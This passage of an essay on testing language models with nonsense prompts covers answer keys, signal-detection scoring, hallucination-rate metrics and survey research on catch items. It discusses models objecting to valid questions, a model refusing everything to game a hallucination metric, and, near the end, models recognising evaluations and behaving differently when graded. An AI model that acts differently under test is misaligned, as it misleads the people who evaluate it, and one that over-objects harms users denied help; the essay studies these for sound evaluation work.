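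Even the 24.5%, or 49 of the 200 sentences, overstates how many were nonsense to everyone. Each sentence received four ratings in context, and only 56 of those 800 ratings were the lowest possible. The 49 sentences therefore received, on average, at most slightly more than one lowest rating each. Either one such rating was enough to classify a sentence as purely nonsensical, or some ratings above the lowest also counted.

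The raters also agreed very little. Olsen and Padó measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put the sentences in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Tau was 0.164, both with and without context. That roughly means that when two raters judge which of two sentences makes more sense, and neither calls it a tie, they pick the same one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

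Some of this disagreement may have been carelessness, since the raters were paid online workers. They may also have raised their second rating because it seemed expected of them, since they had just read a paragraph written to explain the sentence. So the size of the increase is uncertain. But many sentences were rated highly even without an explanation. In the dataset with the most sensible sentences, both raters gave 36% of the examples a 7, including "You use a false needle to draw a thread". These sentences are labelled impossible in the dataset, but a sentence can describe something impossible, or merely odd, without being meaningless.

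The two language models judged the bare sentences more harshly than people did, even though the models could write contexts that people accepted. Olsen and Padó suggest that the people, who kept switching between sentences and contexts, had got used to imagining a context. A tester who asks a model whether a set of questions is nonsense may therefore get a stricter answer key than people would provide, at least from small models like these.

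A fair number of questions are still nonsense, and models should not go along with them. Olsen and Padó asked for a context in which the sentence *could* make sense, and many of the contexts they received were fantasies, jokes or art installations. A pie can know Eva in a children's story, but a manager who asks about software releases is not writing one, and a reply that depends on such a reading would be useless to her. The answer key should depend on whether someone who sincerely asked the question would plausibly have meant something sensible by it.

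### A prompt with a sensible reading

BullshitBench's question about the "per-paragraph fiduciary intensity" of a board's resolution may have a sensible reading. An office assistant with a twelve-page resolution might use the phrase loosely to ask which paragraphs bear most heavily on the directors' duties to the company, so that a lawyer can check those first. A good reply could point to any paragraph that approves a deal in which a director has a personal interest.

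Another user might have seen the phrase somewhere, believe it is an established measure, and want a figure for a report. A model can't distinguish between these users from the question alone.

The best reply would serve both users. It would first say that lawyers have no such measure, then explain which kinds of paragraph deserve the closest reading and why, without scoring them. The assistant would have to read one unnecessary sentence, while the other user would learn that the figure doesn't exist and get something better to put in the report.

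The opening correction is worth including even if few users need it. If a share *q* of users believes in the measure, each of them suffers a harm *H* without a correction, and the correction costs every other user an annoyance *A*, then it pays whenever

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*A*.

If one user in 20 is mistaken, a one-sentence warning is worth including when the harm it prevents for that user is more than 19 times the annoyance it causes each of the others. Putting an imaginary legal measure into a company report is easily that much worse than reading one unnecessary sentence.

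The judges' score of zero for the Gemini 2.0 Flash reply is defensible, even though the question has a sensible reading, because the reply would still have given figures to a mistaken user. An answer key would be harder to defend if it gave full marks to a bare refusal and fewer marks to a reply that corrects the user and then helps.

A model could also ask what the user means by "intensity", which would often be the best response in a real conversation, particularly when the possible meanings call for very different work. But BullshitBench grades a single reply, so the judges have to decide whether a request for clarification counts as a challenge. The question "Do you mean the paragraphs with the most legal risk?" shows that the phrase is unclear to the model, but the model may still be treating it as a standard term.

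### How to check an answer key

Prolific, another company that recruits people for online studies, has rules for bogus items. A statement must have one objectively correct answer, as with "I swim across the Atlantic Ocean to get to work everyday", and must not assume prior knowledge. The second rule would disqualify most of BullshitBench. For example, a respondent needs some knowledge of law to see what is wrong with measuring fiduciary duties by the paragraph. Testers who want hard questions therefore need experts to check them.

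Experts who check the questions shouldn't know the intended answers. If a tester tells a lawyer that 15 questions are all nonsense, the lawyer will easily find something wrong with each. It is better to mix them with real questions from the same field and ask whether each one rests on a mistake, what the mistake is, and what a person who asked it might have wanted. Asking what the person might have wanted is most important, because a lawyer can correctly call a phrase meaningless and still know what a client would mean by it.

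A few experts are not enough to confirm that a question is nonsense. If one competent expert in five would find a sensible reading, the chance that three experts all miss it is 0.8³, or 51%, and the chance that ten all miss it is 11%. Consulting ten experts on each of 100 questions is expensive, so a tester might begin with three per question and consult more only where the question is important or an expert hesitates.

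Ordinary raters are cheaper, but testers would need many of them if they agree as little as Olsen and Padó's did. The reliability of an average over *n* raters is

*nρ* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between two raters. A tau of 0.164 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 if the underlying judgements are normally distributed. Two raters then give a reliability of only 0.4, and it takes about 12 to reach 0.8. Even a reliable average may be wrong for a specialist question, because 12 people who don't know what a fiduciary duty is can agree that a perfectly good question about one is gibberish.

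A tester should also search for real examples of people using the phrase. Jung and Gonen did this on a large scale for the invented terms in PhantomBench. The tester has to search actual documents, because a language model may make up the evidence. In 24 contexts in Olsen and Padó's study, the model claimed that the sentence was an expression from some specialised language. Llama explained "Small bush wins no more" as a saying from poker, but Olsen and Padó found no trace online of this phrase or many others like it.

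Searching works best for single terms, because a question can be nonsense even if every term in it appears in a textbook, and a sensible question may use a combination of words that nobody has written before. Someone also has to read the results, because once a benchmark is public, a search for one of its invented phrases will find the benchmark and articles criticizing it.

Think-aloud interviews can find readings of a question that neither the tester nor a search would turn up. The tester asks people who work in the field to read each question aloud and say what they think it means as they answer, and avoids reacting in any way that would reveal the catch. *Think-aloud interviews* (2019), a guide for statistics teachers, notes that previous work in that field has used the method mostly to check the wording of test questions and to study students' misconceptions. The method would also suit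 BullshitBench well. If two out of eight software managers took the question about tabs and spaces to be about the cost of distracting the team with a big clean-up, the tester would have found a reading that a pass rate could not reveal.

Interviews can also reveal when people give the expected answer for a bad reason. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) reports two studies in which 201 people thought aloud while answering trick questions that required no mathematics. Most, but not all, of the correct answers involved reflection. Similarly, a lawyer might reject the fiduciary question just because the phrase is ugly. That answer would match the key, although the lawyer hasn't identified the mistake.

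When careful experts still disagree about a question, the tester should drop it or rewrite it. Adding one sentence is often enough to resolve the disagreement. If the user in the fiduciary question adds that she needs the official figure for a regulatory filing, the loose reading becomes much less plausible, and a reply that supplies a figure is clearly wrong. The experts have to review the rewritten question, since the new sentence may make the problem too obvious.

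Questions that divide experts are often the subtle ones. If the tester drops them and keeps only those that everyone immediately rejects, the benchmark may end up full of questions as blatant as one about swimming the Atlantic to work, which nearly every model passes. The tester could instead keep a disputed question and accept more than one kind of reply, for example any reply in which the model states how it interprets the question before answering.

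The tester should make these decisions before seeing how the models did. Otherwise the tester can too easily decide that a question is ambiguous because a favourite model failed it. For a benchmark that is already public, the fairest remedy is to have experts who haven't seen the results flag the disputed questions, and then publish each model's score with and without those questions. If experts found a plausible way to make sense of 20 of BullshitBench's questions, those 20 could account for the entire 11-point drop from Gemini 3 Pro to its successor.

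## How can noticing nonsense be told apart from a habit of objecting?

A program that replied "Your question rests on a mistake" to every message would score 100% on BullshitBench, even if the answer key were perfect. The tester also has to ask sensible questions to expose it. Psychologists had a similar problem with people who claim to have heard of everything.

### Overclaiming

In 1972, Phillips and Clancy asked people to rate their familiarity with a list of consumer items, all invented, and added up the ratings. A high total suggests boasting, but a list with no real items can't show what people know. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Paulhus, Harms and colleagues mixed invented items with real ones.

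Their questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories, such as fine arts and physical sciences. Each category contains 12 real items and three foils, and people rate their familiarity with each one from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). The knowledge score measures how much more readily a person claims the real items than the foils, and the overclaiming score measures how readily the person claims items of either kind.

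Someone who claims to know 100 of the 120 real items and 25 of the 30 foils has claimed 83% of each, so the claims are no evidence of knowledge. A second person who claims only 60 real items and three foils (50% and 10%) knows more, but a researcher who counted only the real items would rank the first person higher.

The two scores seem to measure different things. Among 137 Canadian students, the knowledge score predicted IQ (a standardized coefficient of 0.52) but not narcissism. Overclaiming predicted narcissism (0.35) and was only weakly related to IQ (0.17). Students who overclaimed also struck others as boastful after seven short discussion meetings.

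Overclaiming depends on the situation as well as the person. When Paulhus and colleagues warned students that some items did not exist, the students claimed less, though narcissistic students still claimed more than others. The analysis left out students who had missed the warning, which may have affected the comparison. In another study, all 76 students knew that some items were made up, yet they claimed more when asked to make a good impression than when asked to be honest.

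Later researchers have questioned why people claim foils. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* reports no link between overclaiming and the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which conflicts with the 2003 result. It did find a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence, and it suggests that a feeling of knowledge might cause both. On this account, a person who claims a foil may be honestly reporting that the name seems familiar rather than showing off.

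Researchers also disagree about which measure to call overclaiming. *Bible Overclaiming and Intimate Partner Violence*, which asks about invented events such as "The Journey of Aruk", uses the term for the ability to tell real items from fake ones. Paulhus and colleagues call that ability knowledge. A person who claims to know every item would score zero on this measure, as would a person who claims to know none, although only the first overclaims.

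### Discrimination and threshold

Both scores used by Paulhus and colleagues come from signal detection theory, which also works for nonsense prompts. Let *H* be the share of nonsense questions that a model objects to, and *F* the share of sensible questions it objects to (its rate of false objections). The theory assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and that the model objects when this amount passes a threshold. Nonsense questions usually give more evidence than sensible ones, but some sensible questions give more than some nonsense ones.

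The formulas use a function, z, that converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discrimination is

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

and the threshold is

c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)].

A d′ of 0 means that the model can't tell nonsense from sense. A positive c means that it is reluctant to object, and a negative c that it objects readily. An overclaimer, who is reluctant to say "I've never heard of that", is like a model with a high c. (Paulhus and colleagues reverse the sign, so that a higher score means more claims.)

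| Model | Objects to nonsense (*H*) | Objects to sensible questions (*F*) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| Objects to everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | −2.58 |

Because z(100%) is infinite, the last row uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to each count of objections and 1 to each total number of questions. The figures assume 100 questions of each kind.

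A scores 15 points higher than B on the nonsense questions, but B is better at telling nonsense from sensible questions. If B's threshold were lowered until it objected to 90% of the nonsense, as A does, it would object to only 15% of the sensible questions, compared with A's 40%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, B at its original threshold would respond correctly 85% of the time, A 75%, and the model that always objects 50%.

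Even a test with both kinds of question can hide the difference if it reports only one number. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, describe two models that are almost equally accurate at deciding whether to use a software tool (65% and 64%, averaged over cases where they should use it and cases where they shouldn't). Gemma-2-9b rarely uses the tool, even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini uses it most of the time, including when it shouldn't, so their developers would need to make opposite changes.

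A calibration score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, can mislead in a similar way. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) compared Llama-3-Instruct and Mistral on trivia questions. Llama was better calibrated, but Mistral discriminated better (1.97 against 1.39) and had a more permissive threshold.

The threshold needs careful interpretation because it combines everything that might lead a model to favor one response. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was a wise choice, then whether it was a mistake. In four of the 16 models, most of the apparent reluctance to use tools was a preference for the word "No". Paulhus and colleagues had made a similar check by reversing the rating scale for one category, which made no difference. A tester of nonsense prompts could ask both "Does this question make sense?" and "Is anything wrong with this question?".

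Thresholds from different benchmarks are also not comparable, because c is measured from the midpoint between the average nonsense question and the average sensible one on each test. If the tester replaces subtle nonsense with blatant nonsense, the midpoint moves and c changes, even though the model is the same.

A tester can handle BullshitBench's middle grade by calculating d′ and c twice, once counting only clear pushback as an objection and once also counting partial challenges. Paulhus and colleagues did something similar with their rating scale, averaging over six cut-offs.

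### When nonsense is rare

Most questions people ask a model make sense. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 prompts are nonsense. Model A objects to 90 of the 100 nonsense questions and 3,960 of the 9,900 sensible ones, so only about 2% of its objections are warranted. Model B objects to 75 of the nonsense questions and 495 of the sensible ones, so about 13% of its objections are warranted.

A catches 15 more nonsense questions than B but also makes 3,465 more false objections, or 231 for each extra catch. A therefore serves users better only if answering a nonsense question does more than 231 times as much harm as a false objection. That may be true for a question about a drug dose, but it is very unlikely for one about indentation.

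B isn't impressive here either. With the same discrimination, it would have to raise its threshold so far to make even half of its objections warranted that it would catch only about 36% of the nonsense. To object often without annoying everyone, a model has to discriminate better than B does, and changing the threshold can't achieve that.

### Writing matched valid questions

The sensible questions have to resemble the nonsense ones. If the nonsense questions are long and full of jargon while the sensible ones are about capital cities, a model can get a high d′ by objecting to jargon. A matched valid question has the same topic, length and style as a nonsense question, so a model can't use those features to tell them apart.

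A tester could pair the question about how switching from tabs to spaces will affect customer retention with one about how the switch will affect the number of merge conflicts over the next two weeks. The second question makes sense because merge conflicts occur when programmers separately change the same lines of code, and reindenting every file is likely to cause many of them. A model that objects to both questions is reacting to the topic, and one that answers both hasn't checked whether indentation can have the effect in question.

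Dong and colleagues built this kind of control into their own test. One set of four questions pairs a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier with each of two rooms, one very dry and one dangerously wet. The humidifier is a good choice only in the dry room, so a model has to consider the room as well as know what a humidifier does. Across 1,880 such questions, the correct answer for each description of a situation is "yes" as often as "no". A simple program trained on the wording alone did no better than chance when tested on new situations and tools.

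Testers can also score matched questions in pairs, giving credit only when a model both objects to the nonsense question and answers its sensible partner. The model that always objects gets no pairs right. If each model's errors on the two questions are independent, A gets 54% of pairs right and B gets 71%.

### Invented terms and real ones

PhantomBench allows this kind of comparison for terms that do not exist. Jung and Gonen invented 62,411 names, of which 36,901 are technical terms like "entermolecule chemistry" and most of the rest are events. To invent an event, they joined a common pattern to a rarer phrase from the same category. For example, they joined "Methods in" to "Intelligent Human" to name a conference, and "Battle for" to "Wagner" to name a battle.

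They had discarded the 28% of candidate names that already appeared in their collection of documents. The collection stops in 2023 and can't contain everything, so they checked 2,260 of the remaining names in two more ways. A model with access to Google flagged 4.6% as real, and 6.9% appeared in the documents in a slightly different form. Removing either group changed the results by less than their margin of error.

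A reply fails if it gives information about the name as though it were real. Another model judged the replies. Its verdicts on 120 replies agreed with those of four people about as well as the people agreed with each other. The table shows how often some of the models failed on a set of 1,060 invented terms.

| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% |
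| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, little thinking | 4% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

On the full benchmark, the six models that Jung and Gonen tested failed 16.2% of the time when asked whether a name existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The gap is much larger for some other models. Gemini 3.6 Flash must have explained at least 35% of the terms it would have doubted if asked directly. As in the Moses illusion, the model could detect the problem but didn't while answering another question.

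Part of the gap could also come from a shift in the model's threshold for doubting a term. Asking "Does this term exist?" suggests that it may not, and a model could respond by doubting more terms of every kind, including real ones. Comparing how often the model doubts real terms under each wording would test this.

Questions about a term's uses, origins or relatives also produced more failures than questions about when or where it arose. Jung and Gonen suggest that the broader questions leave room for more plausible answers. Waterman, Blades and Spencer found roughly the opposite in children.

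The models also did worse on invented names that more closely resembled the real names they came from, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2). A false sense of familiarity would produce this pattern in people, and something similar may happen in models.

Jung and Gonen then asked eight models about real names, counting a name as common if it appeared at least 500 times in their documents. Most models abstained far less on common names than on invented ones, so they were telling the two apart. But the three models that abstained most on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common names than the other models did. Some of their success therefore comes from a low threshold for abstaining, as with model A.

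Some of these abstentions on common names are not mistakes. In many, the model replied that the concept was real but had no particular date or place, which can be the right answer when someone asks where a scientific idea "took place". Counting them all as false objections would make the models look worse than they are, so the answer key for valid questions needs to be checked as carefully as the one for nonsense questions.

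Rare names, with no more than 15 appearances, gave a different result. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name. The rates for invented names correlated much more strongly with those for rare names (0.78) than with those for common names (0.31). They conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones, which is useful because a program can generate thousands of invented names. However, the 64 combinations come from only eight models, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

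This result suggests that a model may abstain on invented names because they are unfamiliar, rather than because it detects that they don't exist. The correlation doesn't mean that the rates are equal, but if a model abstained equally often on rare and invented names, its d′ between them would be zero, and its abstentions would not distinguish the two. "I don't know this term" is an honest reply to either, but "this term does not exist" is a false objection when the term is merely rare. PhantomBench counts both replies as abstention, so testers would need to count them separately.

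Jung and Gonen also did not test MedGemma or SaulLM on real terms, which limits what one can conclude about these models. MedGemma, a version of Gemma trained on medical material, failed on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, while the ordinary version failed on 90%. MedGemma may have learned which medical terms exist, or just become more cautious about all of them. SaulLM, a legal model, failed on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, while the model it was built from failed on 64%. SaulLM may have become worse at recognizing which legal terms exist, or less cautious about all of them.

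A correct abstention can still mislead the user. Jung and Gonen checked 64 correct abstentions by hand and found false information in 11. Qwen 3 8B answered a question about the invented "Delta Air train crash" by disclaiming any knowledge of such an event, but then described a derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

### Scores that reward guessing

Ordinary benchmarks have the opposite bias to a test made up of nonsense, because they reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The tenth gives at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Under the usual rule, a model that can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others will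 score 70 on average if it guesses and 60 if it abstains.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep making things up partly because developers train them to do well on such tests. They also argue that rare facts are a particular problem. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training, because it has no pattern from which to work out a birthday it has barely seen. The same lack of a pattern may also partly explain why rare and invented names give similar results.

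They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating in the prompt both the penalty and how confident the model should be before it answers. For example, a tester might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses nine points.

To measure discrimination more thoroughly, a tester could also put the same nonsense and valid questions to a model under several stated penalties and calculate *H* and *F* for each. If d′ stays about the same while c changes, the model is moving its threshold as instructed. If c doesn't change either, the instruction isn't affecting the threshold, which can happen. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

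Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, already penalizes guessing in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which asks factual questions and reports both accuracy and a "hallucination rate". To calculate this rate, it takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and finds the share where the model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none.

The rates vary widely. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort. On the version of the test introduced in October, the lowest rate is 4%, shared by two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

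Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, but it guesses far more readily than the Gemini models when it lacks the answer. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. It therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong, or roughly 57% of those it doesn't answer correctly.

A low hallucination rate is therefore easy to misread, because a model with a lower rate can still give more wrong answers. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls Gemini 4 Carbon the model "least likely to hallucinate" in its headline. But a model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses the rest wrongly has a hallucination rate of 100% and gives 10 wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that knows 40% and gives wrong answers to a fifth of the rest has a rate of 20% but gives 12 wrong answers.

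Refusing to answer also lowers a model's hallucination rate. In an earlier snapshot of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, as having the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined nearly everything it didn't know and perhaps some things it did. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy has a weight of 10% in the company's overall index, and avoiding hallucination has a weight of 5%. A model that refused every question would get the full 5% for avoiding hallucination and nothing for accuracy.

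### How many valid questions are enough?

Suppose a tester adds matched valid questions to BullshitBench's 100 nonsense questions, and model B objects to 5% of the valid ones. The table shows a 95% range for B's true rate of false objections. It also shows a 95% range for the share of B's objections that would be warranted if 1% of prompts were nonsense and B caught exactly 75% of those. The last column shows the margin of error for d′, which also includes sampling error from the 100 nonsense questions.

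| Valid questions | False objections | Warranted objections | Margin for d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% to 11% | 6% to 26% | ±0.49 |
| 300 | 3% to 8% | 9% to 20% | ±0.36 |
| 1,000 | 4% to 7% | 10% to 17% | ±0.30 |

With 100 valid questions, a tester could just about tell A from B, whose d′ values differ by 0.78, but would have little idea how often B's objections were warranted in everyday use. About 300 is a reasonable minimum for comparing models that differ this much. Going from 300 to 1,000 improves the estimate of d′ less, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the nonsense questions, but is worthwhile for predicting how often a model will object to its users' valid questions.

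Even if a model makes no false objections in a small test of 100 valid questions, its true rate of false objections could be as high as 3%. At that rate, if only 1% of prompts were nonsense and the model caught 75% of them, about four out of five of its objections would be wrong.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. If a tester writes four close variants of each question, and a model's results on any two variants have a correlation of 0.5, then 300 questions provide only as much information as

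300 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 120

independent ones. Numbers are no obstacle for invented terms, since Jung and Gonen's comparison used 1,060 invented, 1,000 rare and 984 common ones. Questions like those in BullshitBench are harder to supply because experts have to check each one, so a tester who can afford only 300 valid questions should spend the money on 300 different ones.

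## Does being tested change the answers?

Mixing valid questions with nonsense ones gives a fair estimate of false objections only if the nonsense questions don't change how the model answers the valid ones. Survey researchers make the same assumption when they put catch items among their real questions. Several have tested it by giving some people a catch item or a warning first, and their results seem to conflict.

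### Reasoning problems

The University of Michigan's *Online survey researchers should be cautious with trick questions* describes two experiments that David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz published in 2015. Both used an instructional manipulation check disguised as a question about which sports people play.

In the first experiment, half of the participants took the check before the Cognitive Reflection Test and half took it after. The test consists of short maths problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people think of 100. People who took the check first scored higher. The second experiment used a different reasoning task, and people again gave more correct answers after the check.

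According to Kung and colleagues, the effect did not depend on how familiar people were with such checks, so surprise at meeting one can't fully explain it. People seem to learn from the check that a question may contain a trap, and then look for one in the next question. That helps researchers measure how well people can reason, but leads them to underestimate how often the public falls for such problems.

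### Opinions and invented laws

Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, tried the same check with ordinary survey questions. About 1,200 online workers took it either before or after a set of questions whose answers are known to depend on context. For example, 49% of people said the government should make sure everyone has adequate housing when that answer came first, but only 36% did when it came last. If the check made people read more carefully, such effects should have been smaller among those who took it first, but they were not.

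The answers mostly stayed the same. Hauser and colleagues ran 12 comparisons of answers with and without an earlier check, but two of the expected quirks didn't appear even without the check, which leaves ten. The check seemed to matter in only one of these, a question about how important television is in people's leisure time, and the evidence was weak (p = 0.075). If the check had no effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong a little more than half the time.

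One of the ten concerned an invented law, the "Data Sharing Act". Among people who took the check last, 46.5% favoured the act if the previous question was about Google giving users control over their data, but only 9.1% did if it was about the government collecting private emails. They used the previous question to work out what the act was, like the students who had to guess what an "educational contribution" was.

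Hauser and colleagues found no significant change in how much people relied on such clues after the check, although someone who has just caught the researcher in a trick has some reason to stop trusting them. The check might still have made people more willing to say that they had never heard of the act, which is the change that would matter most to a tester of nonsense prompts. The study could not detect this because people had to choose between favouring and opposing the act.

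Kung and colleagues also found little change when they gave 816 American workers a questionnaire about conduct at work, with items such as "Helps others who have been absent". In one study, they gave half of the participants two instructed-response items among the questions. In another, half took an instructional manipulation check first. People who had the instructed-response items scored 0.14 standard deviations higher (Cohen's d) than those who did not, and people who had the manipulation check scored 0.05 higher. Neither difference was significant, but the margin of error was about 0.2, so the instructed-response items could have shifted answers by as much as a third of a standard deviation.

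The comparison also has a problem, because in each study Kung and colleagues excluded 21 people who failed the checks but could exclude nobody from the other group, which had no checks to fail. In the study with instructed-response items, the excluded people scored lower than everyone else. If they made up a tenth of their group and scored half a standard deviation lower, excluding them would raise the group's average by 0.05 standard deviations, about a third of the observed difference, even if the checks had changed nobody's answers. The problem is minor here, because including these people did not change the overall pattern.

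### Warnings and socially desirable answers

A warning makes it explicit that the researcher is checking, which a catch item only implies. Clifford and Jerit (2015), in *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, gave 1,168 Americans one of four messages, or none, at the start of an online survey. The "audit" message said that the researchers check responses carefully and might not use data from people who failed some simple questions. The "anonymity" message added that answers would remain anonymous. The "commitment" message asked people whether they were willing to read carefully, and the "feedback" message promised to show them how their opinions compared with the nation's.

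The survey contained two instructional manipulation checks, one in the middle and one at the end.

| Message | Passed first check | Passed second check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 64% |
| Audit | 66% | 79% |
| Anonymity | 63% | 77% |
| Commitment | 46% | 76% |
| Feedback | 39% | 69% |

The audit message had a large effect. It also told people to expect questions that test whether they are reading, so some may have watched for those questions without reading the others any better. But people who got the message also spent longer on the survey and skipped fewer questions, so they were probably more careful in general.

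Clifford and Jerit worried that people who feel watched would also try to look good. They asked seven questions that each had a socially desirable answer, on topics such as voting, religious attendance and attitudes to race. People who saw no message gave an average of 4.46 desirable answers. None of the messages changed that average by more than 0.15, which is within the margin of error.

The average effects hid differences by education. The commitment and feedback messages each added about 0.4 desirable answers among people with a college degree, but the same statistical model implies a drop of about 0.6 or 0.7 among people who had not finished high school.

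More desirable answers may be true, since educated people do vote more often. Clifford and Jerit therefore checked people's answers about voting and registration against official records. Overall, 34% of the people who had not voted in 2010 said they had. Among non-voters with a college degree, the feedback message raised that share by 31 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise because the group was small, but it suggests that at least some of the extra desirable answers were false.

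Warnings can therefore distort a survey's conclusions without changing its averages. The true correlation between education and being registered to vote was 0.15. It was 0.12 in the answers of people who saw no warning and ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 among those who saw one. A researcher who used a warning would have concluded that education matters about twice as much as it does. Kung and colleagues compared averages and how people interpreted the items, so they could have missed such a distortion.

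More careful thinking probably did not cause the extra desirable answers. If it had, the audit message should have produced the most, because it raised attention the most. The feedback message had no measurable effect on attention but had some of the strongest effects on false claims. People who expect to see how they compare with the nation may want to compare well.

### Do warnings make people more careful?

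Other warnings have had mixed results in earlier experiments reviewed in *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding* (Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues, 2024). When Breitsohl and Steidelmüller (2018) told participants that the survey used methods to assess how carefully they answered, the reliability of the scale (the agreement between related answers) improved. Participants may have read more carefully, but people who know they are being checked may also try to look consistent. In an experiment by Bowling and colleagues, people who saw a warning started answering carelessly considerably later in the survey. Meade and Craig found no benefit from a warning beyond that of having people identify themselves, and people who saw it liked the study less.

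Brühlmann and colleagues ran an experiment in which 812 online workers answered 300 personality questions. One group first read a warning that careless participants would be caught and not paid, a second had to type the warning out, and a third saw no warning.

Asking people just to read the warning had no significant effect on any of nine measures of carelessness. Many probably didn't take it in, since half spent eight seconds or less on the page, and most people need nearly twice that long to read its 55 or so words. Having people type the warning out improved five of the measures, but only slightly (d between 0.16 and 0.25).

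Even that small improvement may not mean anyone became more careful. Only 229 people finished the survey in the typing group, compared with 289 in the group without a warning and 294 in the group that read one. If each group started with about the same number of people willing to finish, roughly 60 people quit because of the typing.

Their departure alone could explain the results for catch items. Without a warning, 55% of people passed all six catch items. At that rate, if the typing group had kept about 291 people, 160 would have passed all six and 131 would have failed at least one. In fact, 144 passed all six and 85 failed at least one. The same figures would result if 16 careful people and 46 careless ones had left and nobody else had changed. The difference in catch-item failures was not statistically significant, but the same kind of departure could also account for the five significant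 improvements.

Catch items can also affect who finishes. Shamon and Berning (2020), in *Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys*, gave German respondents a survey with or without four attention checks. Among unpaid volunteers, 24.5% quit the survey without checks and 16.0% quit the one with them. In a second sample, which was paid one euro for finishing, the rates were 12.7% without checks and about 10% or 11% with them, which is not a significant difference.

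If checks annoyed people into leaving, we would expect the opposite. Among the volunteers, the checks made the most difference to people with little interest in fair pay, the survey's topic. These people may have taken the checks as a sign that the researchers cared about their answers. The 8.5-point difference has a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

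If checks keep bored people in the survey, reactivity is harder to detect, because the average answer may change when different people reach the end, even if nobody answers differently. To separate the two effects, a researcher can ask the important questions at both the start and the end, and compare only people who finished.

### Item type, placement or outcome?

The type of catch item can't explain why the reasoning experiments showed an effect and most of the opinion questions did not. The 2016 surveys used an instructional manipulation check with the same sports question as the 2015 check, adapted from the same source. Kung and colleagues also tried this kind of check, and it had even less effect than their instructed-response items.

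Placement is not a good explanation either. In the 2016 surveys and in Kung and colleagues' study of the manipulation check, people took the check just before the questions it was supposed to affect, as they had in 2015. Hauser and colleagues also moved several questions closer to the check or further away, and found no sign of an effect wearing off. Placement may matter more for instructed-response items scattered through a questionnaire, because people answer some questions before they reach the first such item.

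The kind of question being answered is the most plausible explanation. Someone who suspects a trap in the widget problem can check the answer and correct it, but a question about housing has no correct opinion to check against. Hauser and colleagues propose that catch items affect only "tricky" questions with right answers, but they say that this still needs testing. A researcher could test it by giving the same people both kinds of question in random order after a single catch item.

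This explanation does not account for the social desirability results. A question about whether someone voted is not tricky, but Clifford and Jerit's messages still changed some people's answers. The messages stated a purpose, such as auditing the answers or comparing people with the nation, which gave people a reason to manage the impression they made. An instructional manipulation check gives them much less reason to do that. Reactivity therefore seems to take two forms, looking harder for mistakes and trying to make a better impression.

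### Two ways to affect a model

A person who answers a catch item learns that the survey contains traps, and also remembers the trap while answering the next question. With a language model, a tester can separate these two effects.

An odd prompt can change later replies in the same conversation. The model processes the whole conversation each time it replies, so an earlier nonsense question is still part of its input when the user asks something sensible. Testers can prevent this by sending every question separately, as Tang does. But people often ask a chatbot one confused question and then several good ones in the same conversation, so the effect could still change the answers they get.

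A model can also recognise a test from the prompt alone, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Starting a new conversation does not prevent this, because the clue is in the question. If a model objects to nonsense more often when it thinks it is being graded, the test will overestimate how often it objects to nonsense from users.

### Can models recognise a test?

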